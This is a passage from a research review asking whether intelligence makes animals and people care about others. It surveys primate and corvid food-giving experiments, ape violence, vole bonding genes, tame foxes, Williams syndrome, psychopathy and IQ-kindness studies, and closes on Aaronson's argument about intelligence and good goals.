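| Groups that split and rejoin | 23.8 | 29.4 |

A gap of Δ means that the results support the best model over the other by a factor of e^(Δ/2). For brain size, the factor is about 21,000 without humans and 2.3 million with them. A sample of 14 or 15 species is too small to take these figures literally, but allomaternal care clearly fitted the results much better than brain size did.

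Among the non-human primates, species with larger brains gave slightly less. Marmosets and tamarins have small brains and also get a great deal of help with their young, and the effect of brain size disappeared when the team took allomaternal care into account, so the trend doesn't show that intelligence makes primates selfish. Adding humans probably cancelled the trend, because humans have large brains and the children gave generously. With them included, brain size predicted giving no better than cooperative hunting did. The children's score was close to what the results for other primates would predict from the amount of help human mothers get.

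Burkart's team also looked at who fed whom. Common marmoset mates fed each other less often than chance would predict, which is evidence against bonds between mates explaining the giving. Lion tamarin mates did favour each other, but they passed more than a third of that food on to an infant. When the team removed the breeding female for a session, the others still delivered food in 90 per cent of trials.

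### Helpers, tolerance and dependence

According to the cooperative breeding hypothesis, which Burkart's team favours, helpers in a species with shared childcare have to feed and carry the young without waiting to be asked. Selection should therefore favour a general readiness to give, including to adults. Most helpers are related to the young, so Hamilton's rule can explain how this motive began, but unrelated animals that join these groups often help just as much. Other great ape mothers raise their young largely alone. The team suggests that our ancestors began to share childcare when they moved into the savannah, where the young could not easily find food for themselves. If this is right, humans and marmosets evolved their generosity separately because they faced a similar problem.

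The self-domestication hypothesis proposes instead that selection against aggression makes animals more tolerant, and that generosity is a by-product. Its supporters often cite bonobos, which are reputed to be gentler than chimpanzees. But Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, note that studies of tolerance in the two species have produced contrasting findings.

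The interdependence hypothesis, a broader proposal, is that animals help those they depend on. They may depend on the whole group, as when everyone raises the young, or only on a few allies. Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues (2026), in *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, studied this in six species of macaque. Two monkeys had to pull both ends of a string at the same time to get food. Pairs succeeded more often in species with strict hierarchies, but only about 32 per cent of possible pairs ever cooperated in the most despotic societies, compared with 89 per cent in the most egalitarian ones. Strict hierarchies can therefore produce close cooperation, but mainly among family and friends.

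### Crows, bonobos and parrots

Later teams adapted the group service test to other animals. For birds, they replaced the handle with a perch on a seesaw. A bird on the perch tipped food towards another bird but could not reach the food itself, and the food rolled away if the first bird left.

| Species | Food delivered in the last two sessions | Do others help the parents? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie (two groups) | 98% and 64% | Yes |
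| Carrion crow | 57% | Sometimes |
| New Caledonian crow (two groups) | 70% and 0% | Not known |
| Jackdaw | 33% | No |
| Raven | 21% | No |
| Large-billed crow | 16% | No |
| Rook | 2% | No |
| Siberian jay (two groups) | 0% and 0% | No |
| Eclectus parrot | 98% | Yes |
| Blue-headed macaw | 94% | No |
| Galah | 78% | No |
| African grey parrot | 25% | No |
| Chimpanzee | 12% | No |
| Bonobo | 2% | No |

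The figures for the crow family come from *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues, 2020), which tested 72 birds of eight species. Birds from the two cooperatively breeding species used the perch more often, as the primate results would suggest. But the effect came mainly from females, and it became unreliable when the team analysed females alone. Males from species that nest in colonies gave more than other males, which fits the self-domestication hypothesis better, since birds that nest close together have to tolerate their neighbours.

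Only 12 of the birds landed on the perch significantly more often when they could feed another bird than when the bowl was empty or blocked. Some of the low scores may also have causes other than a lack of generosity. Only 3 of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus, the Siberian jays were the only birds tested in the wild, and the New Caledonian crow group that delivered nothing had just two members. In the other New Caledonian group, one young bird delivered 95 per cent of the food. The corvid results therefore give the cooperative breeding hypothesis some support, but much less than the primate results do.

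Bonobos offered a clearer test because the two main hypotheses made opposite predictions about them. The cooperative breeding hypothesis predicted little giving, since bonobos raise their young without much help, while the self-domestication hypothesis predicted a lot. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, tested a group of 13 at a Belgian zoo. In 350 trials, young bonobos delivered food eight times and adults never did. In a separate test like Silk's, the bonobos chose the generous option 53 per cent of the time when a companion could benefit and 49 per cent when it could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

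Earlier reports of helpful bonobos mostly involved young animals, and the three that gave food in the Belgian group were also young. The team suggests that young bonobos may be more tolerant, or may be worse at stopping themselves from pulling. But the study tested only one group, and two females took all the food in the trials where the puller could feed itself, so the others may have had little reason to come near.

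The results from parrots make the pattern less clear. In *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025) tested one group from each of four species. Eclectus parrots, the only cooperative breeders, gave the most, and males did most of the giving. In the wild, several male eclectus may feed the same nesting female. But blue-headed macaws, which raise their young in pairs, gave almost as much. Male parrots from species that nest in colonies gave less than the others, in contrast to the corvids. With only four species, the team could not separate the effects of breeding, nesting and tolerance.

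Two eclectus parrots and two galahs also learned to exploit the test, which can make the results harder to interpret. On every sixth trial, the bird on the perch could feed itself, and sitting there during the control trials made that trial come sooner. Excluding these four birds lowered the eclectus delivery rate over all sessions from 99 to 49 per cent but changed little else in the analysis.

The African greys' results show that a single percentage is a poor guide to how generous a species is, because much can depend on the test. Their rate fell to 25 per cent by the end of the main sessions but reached 82.5 per cent when the team repeated the test after a break of some weeks. In an earlier experiment, African greys passed tokens to a partner that needed them to get food, while blue-headed macaws did not, the reverse of the group service result. One or two African greys may have kept the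 others away from the food.

### Objections to the cooperative breeding hypothesis

The biologist Alex Thornton and his colleagues are the hypothesis's most persistent critics. In *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2016), they point out that the experiments test for behaviour that wild marmosets and tamarins rarely show. Adults give food to the young, but usually only after the young beg, and often resist even then. When food passes between adults in the wild, the dominant female has usually stolen it. A motive for feeding infants might not make an animal generous in general.

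Thornton's team also objects to combining different kinds of help. Allomaternal care includes care by fathers, which is common in species where no one else helps the mother. The team sees no reason why a helper would need different motives from a father, who may respond to hormones and to the sight or sound of infants. If they are right, the primate result may reflect family care in general rather than cooperative breeding. This might also explain why some parrot and crow species without helpers gave so much, since both parents care for the young in many of them.

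Marshall-Pescini and colleagues point out that Burkart's team always ran the trials with the mesh after the main test, so the animals may have pulled less because they were losing interest. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* (Burkart and van Schaik, 2020) reports that marmosets' giving does depend on whether others are there to receive the food. The marmosets also held the board until another had taken the food, and when a partner left food uneaten, they looked to see where it was. They therefore seem to have been trying to get the food to somebody, though perhaps not out of concern for that individual's welfare.

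Differences within a single species also provide some supporting evidence. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, analysed 49 common marmosets from 11 families and found that families with more female helpers gave less. Grown daughters may compete with their mother to breed, so they are less dependable helpers than sons. Among the sons, those with more experience of rearing infants gave more. The marmosets all have much the same brain, so something other than intelligence must explain these differences.

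Captivity could distort the results in either direction. Zoo animals have regular meals, which should reduce competition over food, but they also need each other less. *Higher social tolerance in wild versus captive common marmosets* reports that wild marmosets were more tolerant than captive ones, so captivity does not seem to have created the species' tolerance. Captive parrots, however, may operate a test device simply out of boredom.

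The small number of species is a more serious limitation. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out that all the cooperative breeders in the primate comparison, apart from humans, came from one family, the callitrichids. Their generosity may have evolved only once, in an ancestor with other unusual features, and the statistical allowance for ancestry cannot fully correct for that. The magpies and eclectus parrots belong to separate lineages, but together they add only three groups. Verspeek and colleagues list cooperative breeders that have failed other tests of giving, including meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, and species without helpers that have passed, including long-tailed macaques and cichlid fish. So shared childcare cannot be necessary for generosity, and it may not be sufficient.

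### Where intelligence fits in

Brain size is a poor measure of intelligence, so the case against a link between intelligence and giving would be weak if it rested on brain size alone. Barton and Barrett compare relying on brain size to judging an engine's design by its size. A larger engine may accelerate faster, but its size explains little about how it works differently from other engines. Brain size is even less useful for comparing birds with primates, because crows and parrots have far more neurons for the size of their brains.

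But the mismatch between intelligence and generosity appears even without comparing brain sizes. Chimpanzees do better than tamarins on almost any ordinary problem-solving test, yet the tamarins gave far more. Ravens gave much less than azure-winged magpies, and Horn's team saw no reason to think that the less generous corvids were less intelligent. These results would be surprising if greater intelligence by itself made animals generous. A smaller effect could still exist, since 15 species are too few to detect one.

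Intelligence may affect how an animal helps more than whether it wants to. Verspeek and colleagues note that flexible help with another animal's problem, which requires working out what that animal is trying to do, appears mainly in species such as great apes, dolphins and elephants. A tamarin that wants to feed its companions can do little for them beyond passing food. A chimpanzee can understand a wider range of needs, but often seems not to want to meet them unless prompted. On this view, greater intelligence would make an animal better at helping only if it already cared about others, and would not make it start to care.

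Burkart's team proposes that the motive to help came first and intelligence followed. Our ancestors may have had roughly the thinking skills of other great apes when they began to share childcare. Their willingness to share information as well as food could then have made teaching, language and joint projects possible. If so, species that develop technology might usually be caring, but their intelligence would not be the cause.

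Thornton and colleagues think this explanation overstates the role of shared childcare. Helpers may save a mother energy, but selection could favor using it for more offspring instead of bigger brains, as seems to have happened in marmosets and tamarins. Their lineage split from that of the capuchins more than 20 million years ago, over three times as long ago as humans split from chimpanzees, and their brains are still small. Humans are the only primate known to combine extensive helping with a very large brain, and one case is not enough to show that helping led to the large brain.

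The experiments provide even less evidence about whether reasoning could change what a mind wants, because none of the animals can consider an argument for kindness. They also measure several different motives. A rat that frees a companion from water may be responding to its distress, but the animals waiting for food in the group service test were neither hungry nor in trouble, so feeding them need not involve compassion. Nearly all of the species tested are mammals or birds whose young depend on at least one parent for weeks or years, so the results may reveal little about an intelligent descendant of octopuses.

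## How brain and development shape social motives: findings from 1999 to 2026

If intelligence does not make an animal care about others, something else in its brain or upbringing must. To find out what, researchers have compared closely related animals that are about equally clever but treat one another very differently. They have also studied people whose interest in others does not match their intelligence, such as children with an intellectual disability who are unusually drawn to strangers, and adults of ordinary intelligence who seem indifferent to the harm they do. Changes to particular genes and brain regions can greatly alter social motives, though later research has complicated several of the best-known findings.

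### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos separated between one and two million years ago. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees and 34 bonobos on a large set of problems and found that the two species performed similarly overall. Chimpanzees did better on problems involving tools and physical causes, while bonobos did better at working out what others were thinking or trying to do.

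Chimpanzees kill each other far more often than bonobos do. In 2014 Michael Wilson and his colleagues pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers had seen 58 and inferred or suspected the rest, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Researchers had watched the chimpanzees for a combined 426 years and the bonobos for 92, so at the chimpanzee rate there would have been about 33 killings by bonobos. About two-thirds of the chimpanzee killings were attacks on other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim by eight to one. Killing was no more common at sites with more human disturbance.

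Chimpanzees also kill other chimpanzees they know well. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the largest known group of wild chimpanzees, at Ngogo in Uganda, split permanently in two. The group had held together for the first two decades of research. It began to polarise in 2015 and had divided by 2018 (University of Arizona, *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence*, 2026). Members of the new Western group then attacked the Central group, killing seven adult males and 17 infants by 2024. Four more deaths in 2025 and 2026 brought the total to 28 (Prothom Alo, *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree*). One victim was Morton, whose friend Garrison had ended up on the other side (Dunn, *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*, 2026). Sandel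 says that "new group identities overrode cooperative relationships that existed for years" (Arizona State University, *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'*, 2026). The chimpanzees presumably still recognised their old companions, so a loss of knowledge would not explain the change.

Bonobos are less gentle than this contrast suggests. In 2024 Maud Mouginot and her colleagues reported that male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were aggressive about three times as often as male chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania. This held even for physical attacks alone. But the study covered fewer than 30 males, and a comparison of two other sites found more physical aggression among male chimpanzees. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, therefore compared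 22 zoo groups, with 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos. They found no overall difference in aggression between the species. Male chimpanzees attacked females more, and female bonobos attacked males more. Groups of the same species varied so much that bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive.

Zoo groups never meet hostile neighbours, so this study could not test aggression between groups, where the two species differ most. Frequent squabbling may also have little to do with killing. *Origins of violence* compared many primate species and found that those in which mild aggression was more frequent were no more likely to kill.

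Chimpanzees and bonobos might differ in killing more because of their circumstances than their motives. Bryon and colleagues note that bonobos live where food is more plentiful and more evenly spread, which lets females stay together and support one another against males. A chimpanzee travelling with seven companions can kill a lone neighbour at little risk, but a bonobo may rarely get the chance. Killing can also bring large benefits. Before the split, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed many of their neighbours and took over land. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that females then had more young and more of the infants survived. But at Taï, in Ivory Coast, killings stayed rare even when the population was denser, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*. Nobody knows whether bonobos would start killing if they lived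 like the Ngogo chimpanzees. The apes show that roughly the same kind of intelligence can accompany very different treatment of outsiders, but an experiment is needed to show what produces the difference.

### How a male vole comes to prefer his mate

Biologists have run such experiments on voles, small rodents that look like mice. Prairie voles usually settle with one mate, and both parents care for the young, while meadow voles live alone and mate with several partners. *The neural circuits of monogamous behavior* traces this difference to prairie voles evolving where food and good territories were sparse and meadow voles evolving where they were plentiful.

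Vasopressin is a hormone that also carries signals in the brain, where it acts on receptors, proteins to which it binds. Prairie voles have many more of one type, the V1a receptor, in the ventral pallidum, which is part of the brain's reward system. In 2004 Lim, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, proposed that a male forms a bond in these steps:

1. While he mates, he learns to recognise the female by her smell.
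2. Mating also releases dopamine in the reward system, and vasopressin activates the V1a receptors there.
3. Because these signals coincide, his brain links the reward to that female's smell.
4. He later seeks her out in preference to other females.

A male meadow vole has similar dopamine receptors but few V1a receptors in the ventral pallidum, so the third step fails. To test this, the team used a virus to insert the prairie vole's V1a receptor gene into that region in adult male meadow voles. Each male spent 24 hours with a female, then three hours free to sit with her or with a stranger. All 11 treated males huddled longer with their partner than with the stranger, compared with 12 of 20 control animals, which is close to chance. When the team blocked a dopamine receptor before the males met their partners, the preference disappeared.

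The team did not test the voles' problem-solving, but the treatment affected one small brain region in adult animals, so a general increase in intelligence is an unlikely explanation. The treated males spent no more time with strangers than the controls did, so the gene did not make them friendlier to everyone. They approached pups sooner and stayed nearer to them, but did not retrieve or groom them more. Only six males from each group took the pup test, so it could have missed a modest effect.

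The explanation of how the difference evolved has held up less well. The team suggested that a stretch of repeated DNA beside the receptor gene had helped to make prairie voles monogamous, but in 2006 Sabine Fink and her colleagues found similar repeats in many vole species that are not monogamous. The same gene attracted attention in apes because, as *AVPR1A RS3 and relationship maintenance processes in newlywed couples* recounts, humans and bonobos resemble each other there more than either resembles chimpanzees. But many chimpanzees turned out to carry the longer, human-like version. The receptor alone also doesn't easily explain differences within a species. *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles* reports that such differences were not heritable and were only weakly associated with how many V1a receptors a male had.

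### Bonding without the oxytocin receptor

Oxytocin, a close chemical relative of vasopressin, once seemed just as important, particularly in females. Infusing it into a female prairie vole's brain made her prefer a male she had met, and blocking it prevented the preference (*The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*). But Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues bred three lines of prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor, and after a week of living with a mate, both males and females still preferred that mate to a stranger (*Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, 2023). They also looked after their young, but mothers without the receptor weaned fewer and lighter pups, probably because they released less milk.

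The earlier drugs might also have affected other receptors. Alternatively, voles that lack the oxytocin receptor from conception might develop another way of bonding, perhaps through the V1a receptor, which also binds oxytocin. The researchers found no signs that vasopressin had taken over oxytocin's role, but could not rule out subtle changes.

The oxytocin receptor seems to make bonding in voles more reliable without being essential to it. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of activity in the nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward system, while voles met, mated and chose between partners and strangers. Females without the receptor preferred their partners within six hours, as normal females did. After five days all ten normal males preferred their partners, but only five of nine males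 without the receptor clearly did so, and three strongly preferred the stranger. Those three also showed little difference in brain activity between partner and stranger. With so few animals, the proportions are uncertain. If voles can form attachments by more than one chemical route, an unrelated species would not need oxytocin to form them.

Attachment to a mate is very different from compassion, and a bonded prairie vole typically attacks strangers. In 2016, however, James Burkett and his colleagues found behavior closer to compassion when prairie voles groomed a familiar companion much more after it had received shocks out of their sight. Prairie voles did not do this for strangers, and meadow voles did not do it even for familiar companions. A drug that blocked oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that in humans responds to other people's pain, stopped the extra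 grooming. Because that experiment relied on a drug, the 2023 result also gives some reason to doubt whether the receptor is essential for this behavior.

### MDMA and the solitary octopus

Octopuses have their own versions of oxytocin and vasopressin, so this family of signals is older than the split between their lineage and ours. But the 2018 octopus drug study concerned serotonin. From the middle chamber of a three-chamber tank, an octopus could visit an object on one side or a male octopus under a perforated container on the other. After a bath containing MDMA, the animals spent more time with the male and touched his container with the undersides of their bodies and arms.

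The experiment had only four animals and no placebo group, and its timing was also a problem. In their commentary on *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, Amodio and colleagues point out that three of the four had met the same male the day before. These three may have lost interest in him by the end of that day and regained it overnight. Octopuses also spread their undersides over objects when they hunt, play or solve problems, so this kind of touch isn't necessarily friendly.

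If a larger, controlled study found the same effect, it would suggest that solitary animals retain some ability to tolerate company, which they need at least for mating, but normally suppress that ability. Evolution might then make a solitary lineage more sociable by weakening the suppression, without building sociability from nothing. But serotonin also affects feeding and movement, among other things, and a drugged octopus could stay near another without caring what happens to the other animal.

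### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia only for tameness towards people. He and Lyudmila Trut started with 130 animals from fur farms. In each generation, experimenters offered the cubs food and tried to stroke them, then bred only the tamest, about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females. The foxes otherwise had little contact with people, so training could not explain the results.

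Trut described the outcome in 1999, after the project had bred some 45,000 foxes. The share of cubs that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, as puppies do, was 18 per cent by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth. After 12 generations, the foxes' blood levels of stress hormones were little more than half those of ordinary farmed foxes. When the researchers gave tame mothers' cubs to aggressive mothers to raise, and vice versa, the cubs still grew up to resemble their biological parents.

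Selection may have acted mainly on fear. A fox that is not afraid of people can get used to them and learn to enjoy their company, but it need not be any kinder, and the experimenters never tested for kindness. The starting population is also disputed. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and her colleagues traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept them since the late nineteenth century and had probably already favoured calm ones. This casts doubt on claims that selecting for tameness produced floppy ears and spotted coats, but less doubt on the claim that tameness is inherited.

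In 2005 Brian Hare and his colleagues found that fox cubs from the tame line were better than ordinary cubs at finding food by following a person's pointing, although nobody had bred them for this. The tame cubs may have paid more attention to people because they were less afraid. If so, a change in motive improved a social skill, the reverse of the idea that better understanding makes animals friendlier.

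### Sociable dogs and Williams syndrome

Dogs descend from wolves but are much keener on human company, even compared with wolves raised by hand. In 2017 Bridgett vonHoldt, Monique Udell and their colleagues compared 18 dogs with 10 hand-raised wolves. The dogs spent more time close to people, and the most sociable animals tended to have insertions or other changes in and around two genes called GTF2I and GTF2IRD1. This association could easily mislead, because the sample was small and dogs differ from wolves in many other genes, so any variant common in dogs will appear to go with friendliness. In 2022 Kathleen Morrill and her colleagues analysed surveys of more than 18,000 pet dogs and DNA from about 2,000 of them. Breed explained only about 9 per cent of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs.

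Researchers were interested in the two genes because people with Williams syndrome have only one copy of each. The syndrome results from the loss of about 26 neighbouring genes on one copy of chromosome 7. Most people with it are intellectually disabled, with IQs that average between 50 and 60, and they are strikingly interested in other people. In 2004 Teresa Doyle and her colleagues surveyed the parents of 64 children with Williams syndrome, 31 with Down syndrome and 27 with neither. Parents described the children with Williams syndrome as more sociable than the other two groups and readier to approach strangers. Since children with Down syndrome also have intellectual disabilities, intellectual disability alone does not produce this degree of friendliness.

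Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and his colleagues separated the two more directly in 2005 by studying 13 people with the syndrome whose intelligence was in the normal range. Their amygdala, a brain region that responds to threats, reacted less than usual to angry or frightened faces and more than usual to threatening scenes without people. They seemed to be less afraid of people in particular. In 2010 Andreia Santos and her colleagues told stories to 20 white children with the syndrome and 20 without, and asked which of two pictured people had done something good or bad. The children without the syndrome tended to assign the bad acts to people with darker skin, but those with it did not. Both groups showed the usual gender stereotypes. The study was small, but it suggests that some group prejudice depends on social fear, so clearer reasoning is not the only way to reduce it.

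Being quick to approach people is different from caring about them. Children with Williams syndrome may find it hard to hold back from a stranger even when they know they should, and many are anxious and struggle to keep friends. There is some evidence that they also feel concern for others. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan found that when an experimenter pretended to have hurt her knee, these children showed more sympathy than children with Prader–Willi syndrome, another genetic condition that affects learning. Yet they were no better at working out what another person falsely believed. They therefore seem to have had more concern without better perspective-taking, though a more expressive child might also look more sympathetic.

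### Psychopathy and intelligence

People with psychopathic traits show roughly the opposite pattern. Psychologists often assess psychopathy in prisoners with a 20-item checklist. An interviewer scores each item from 0 to 2 after talking to the prisoner and reading the file. The items form four groups: interpersonal traits such as charm and lying, emotional traits such as callousness and lack of guilt, an impulsive way of life, and a record of antisocial acts. Fiction often portrays psychopaths as brilliant, while an older clinical view held that low intelligence made people callous.

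Intelligence appears to have little relation to psychopathy. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and his colleagues combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between the two. A larger meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and her colleagues in 2019 put the correlation at −0.07. At that correlation, people one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would, on average, have an IQ about one point below the population average.

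More intelligent people scored slightly higher on the interpersonal traits of psychopathy and slightly lower on the emotional ones, a difference the overall figure hides. Supporters of the claim that reasoning leads to kindness could cite the link between lower intelligence and callousness, the part of psychopathy that matters most here. But the link is weak, and it doesn't show whether one affects the other or something else affects both. Studies of prisoners also leave out people whose intelligence kept them out of prison, which may distort the correlation.

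In 2013 Harma Meffert and her colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched films of hands that caressed, hit or pushed away another hand. The offenders showed less activity than the other men in brain regions that were also active when the men felt such touches themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders may have been able to share feelings but seldom did so unprompted. But activity in these regions is an indirect measure of feeling, and a man could follow the instruction without coming to care about the people in the films. Jarkko Jalava and his colleagues warned in 2021 that reviews of brain scans in psychopathy had neglected many null results, so no single brain abnormality can yet explain the condition.

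In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett drew a conclusion more favourable to Kant. She argued that psychopaths reason badly about what they should do, since they often wreck their own plans for trivial rewards. She contrasted them with autistic people who have trouble reading others' feelings but are very conscientious and seem to be motivated by wanting to act for good reasons. If she is right, psychopaths don't show that a fully rational person could be indifferent to others, though they still show that someone can do about as well as most people on IQ tests and care very little about others. Her comparison also suggests that concern for others can develop in more than one way, though critics reply that many autistic people feel others' distress strongly once they notice it.

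### Prefrontal damage in infancy

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, in infancy. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who behaved normally, and both scored about average on standard intelligence tests. Both stole and lied, and neither expressed guilt. The woman also assaulted people, and she neglected the needs of the baby she had at 18. The man showed no interest in the child he had fathered.

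People who injure the same region as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still explain what is right. These two patients could not, and they reasoned about stories of moral conflict mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as young children tend to. Anderson's team concluded that the injuries had prevented them from learning social and moral rules.

The study had only two patients, and their injuries differed. Its explanation for their behaviour involves learning as well as feeling. Both patients did badly in a gambling game in which most people learn to avoid the risky decks of cards, so they may have been unable to learn from the consequences of their actions, even the consequences for themselves. A 2014 study from the same university, by Bradley Taber-Thomas and his colleagues, supports the idea that age at injury matters. The eight people they tested, who had damaged the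 region in childhood or adolescence, were more willing than people injured as adults to approve of harming others for selfish ends. But other reports of early frontal damage describe a range of outcomes, and doctors are more likely to publish a case when the behaviour is dramatic.

The human cases are fairly good evidence that concern for others depends on more than general intelligence. Intelligence can be low while friendliness is high, as in Williams syndrome, or ordinary while concern is very low, and a single factor could not easily produce both patterns. The cases involve fear of people, attention to feelings and learning from consequences, so they do not suggest a single "compassion centre". They also all concern human brains with one part altered, so they cannot rule out that a far better reasoner than any human would come to care about others by some other route.

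### What upbringing can change

An inherited brain system still needs experience to develop. In *The oxytocin system promotes resilience to the effects of neonatal isolation*, Barrett, Arambula and Young (2015) separated prairie vole pups from their families for three hours a day during the first two weeks of life. As adults, the isolated females were worse at forming a preference for a partner. Isolated females with more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens spent a larger share of their time with their partner, so isolation seems to have affected them less. Dogs also need early contact with people, despite thousands of years of domestication. In 1961 Daniel Freedman and his colleagues reported that puppies that had no contact with people until they were 14 weeks old stayed fearful of them.

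Genes and upbringing also both contribute to callousness in children. In a 2005 study of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins, Essi Viding and her colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes. Twin studies cannot easily separate the effects of genes from the ways parents respond to a difficult child. Adoption studies can do this better, because the parents who raise the child have not passed on their genes. In a 2016 study of 561 adoptive families, Luke Hyde and his colleagues found that toddlers were more callous if their biological mothers had a history of serious antisocial behaviour. But this inherited risk had little effect if the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child.

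The strongest evidence that care can change callousness comes from an experiment in Romania. Beginning in 2001, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah randomly assigned 136 young children from institutions in Bucharest either to foster families or to the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. Kathryn Humphreys and her colleagues assessed the children at age 12 and found that boys who had gone to foster families were less callous than boys who had not, but found no such effect in girls. The foster children had also scored about eight points higher on intelligence tests at age four. Because better care raised intelligence and, in boys, reduced callousness, the more intelligent children in this group could be kinder on average even if neither trait affected the other.

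## Whether more intelligent people are kinder: evidence from 2006 to 2026

Large studies find that more intelligent people give to charity and vote more often. But almost half of that link seems to come from family background, and the link does not hold for every kind of generosity.

### Gifted children and rising test scores

Thompson (2025) writes in *Solace* that "brighter minds tend toward increased compassion." Thompson is a consultant who has chaired a committee for gifted families at Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. The evidence comes mainly from studies of exceptional children. In the 1920s Lewis Terman studied more than 1,500 gifted children and found that the nine-year-olds did as well on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability as ordinary 14-year-olds. Miraca Gross later gave Australian children with very high IQs a test of moral reasoning. A boy with an IQ of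 163 scored 48, compared with averages of 28.7 for high school students and 44.1 for university students.

Gross's test has people judge which considerations matter most in a moral dilemma, so it measures moral reasoning rather than behaviour. Terman found many of the children he studied by asking teachers to name their brightest pupils, and teachers may have favoured the well-behaved ones. Thompson also discusses Ted Kaczynski, the bomber with an IQ of 167, and blames a traumatic hospital stay when he was a baby. That may be right, but if we can blame trauma for any genius's cruelty, no case could count against the theory.

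Personality research gives little support to the theory that more intelligent people are kinder. Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, and the one closest to kindness is agreeableness. According to *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, gifted people differ reliably from others on only two of the five, being more open to new ideas and less prone to anxiety and low moods. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* reports a correlation of −0.24 between cognitive ability and agreeableness, so the abler people in that study tended to be somewhat less agreeable.

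The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a historical version of the argument in *Taming the devil within us* (2011), claiming that people are getting smarter and that the world is becoming more peaceful as a result. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. The largest gains were in abstract reasoning, such as completing analogies and patterns, according to Big Think's summary of Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker thinks abstract reasoning also helps people step back from their own point of view and see that other groups have similar claims. He describes the result with Singer's image of an escalator of reason.

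Flynn suggested a similar mechanism. *The story of what was hidden in our genes*, from the Cambridge Psychometrics Centre, describes a lecture in which he considered asking a white supremacist how he would feel if he had been born black. Someone who isn't used to hypothetical questions may refuse to answer. Flynn recalled that his father, born in 1885, had replied to a similar question by asking who had ever woken up black.

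But someone can understand the question and still give a terrible answer. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi who sincerely agrees that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish. This Nazi understands the hypothetical, and his reasoning is impartial in form. Flynn's question works on people who already care more about what happens to them than about racial purity, which is fortunately nearly everyone.

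The dates also fit Pinker's theory badly. European homicide rates fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth, but most of that fall happened before IQ tests existed. While scores were rising, there were two world wars, and the American murder rate doubled between 1960 and 1980. Pinker also credits stronger states, trade and the growing influence of women, so he can explain declines that came before the rise in scores, but this makes it hard to tell how much reasoning contributed. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in IdeaFestival's *Our broad, sober, rational, far-reaching sympathies*, found the book's tone "self-congratulatory" because it praises the outlook of educated Western liberals, who are also the people most likely to read it.

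### Scientists under Nazism

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits education with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women, among other things. He accepts that a brilliant mind could have terrible goals, but thinks this would be unusual and would normally take some effort to bring about.

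Aaronson's main example is the Second World War. He writes that the Nazis who held doctorates and professorships were "mostly mediocrities" who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. Planck and Hilbert despised Hitler's ideas. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. The Allies had Einstein and other refugees of his generation, along with Alan Turing, John von Neumann and many others. Aaronson concludes that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people.

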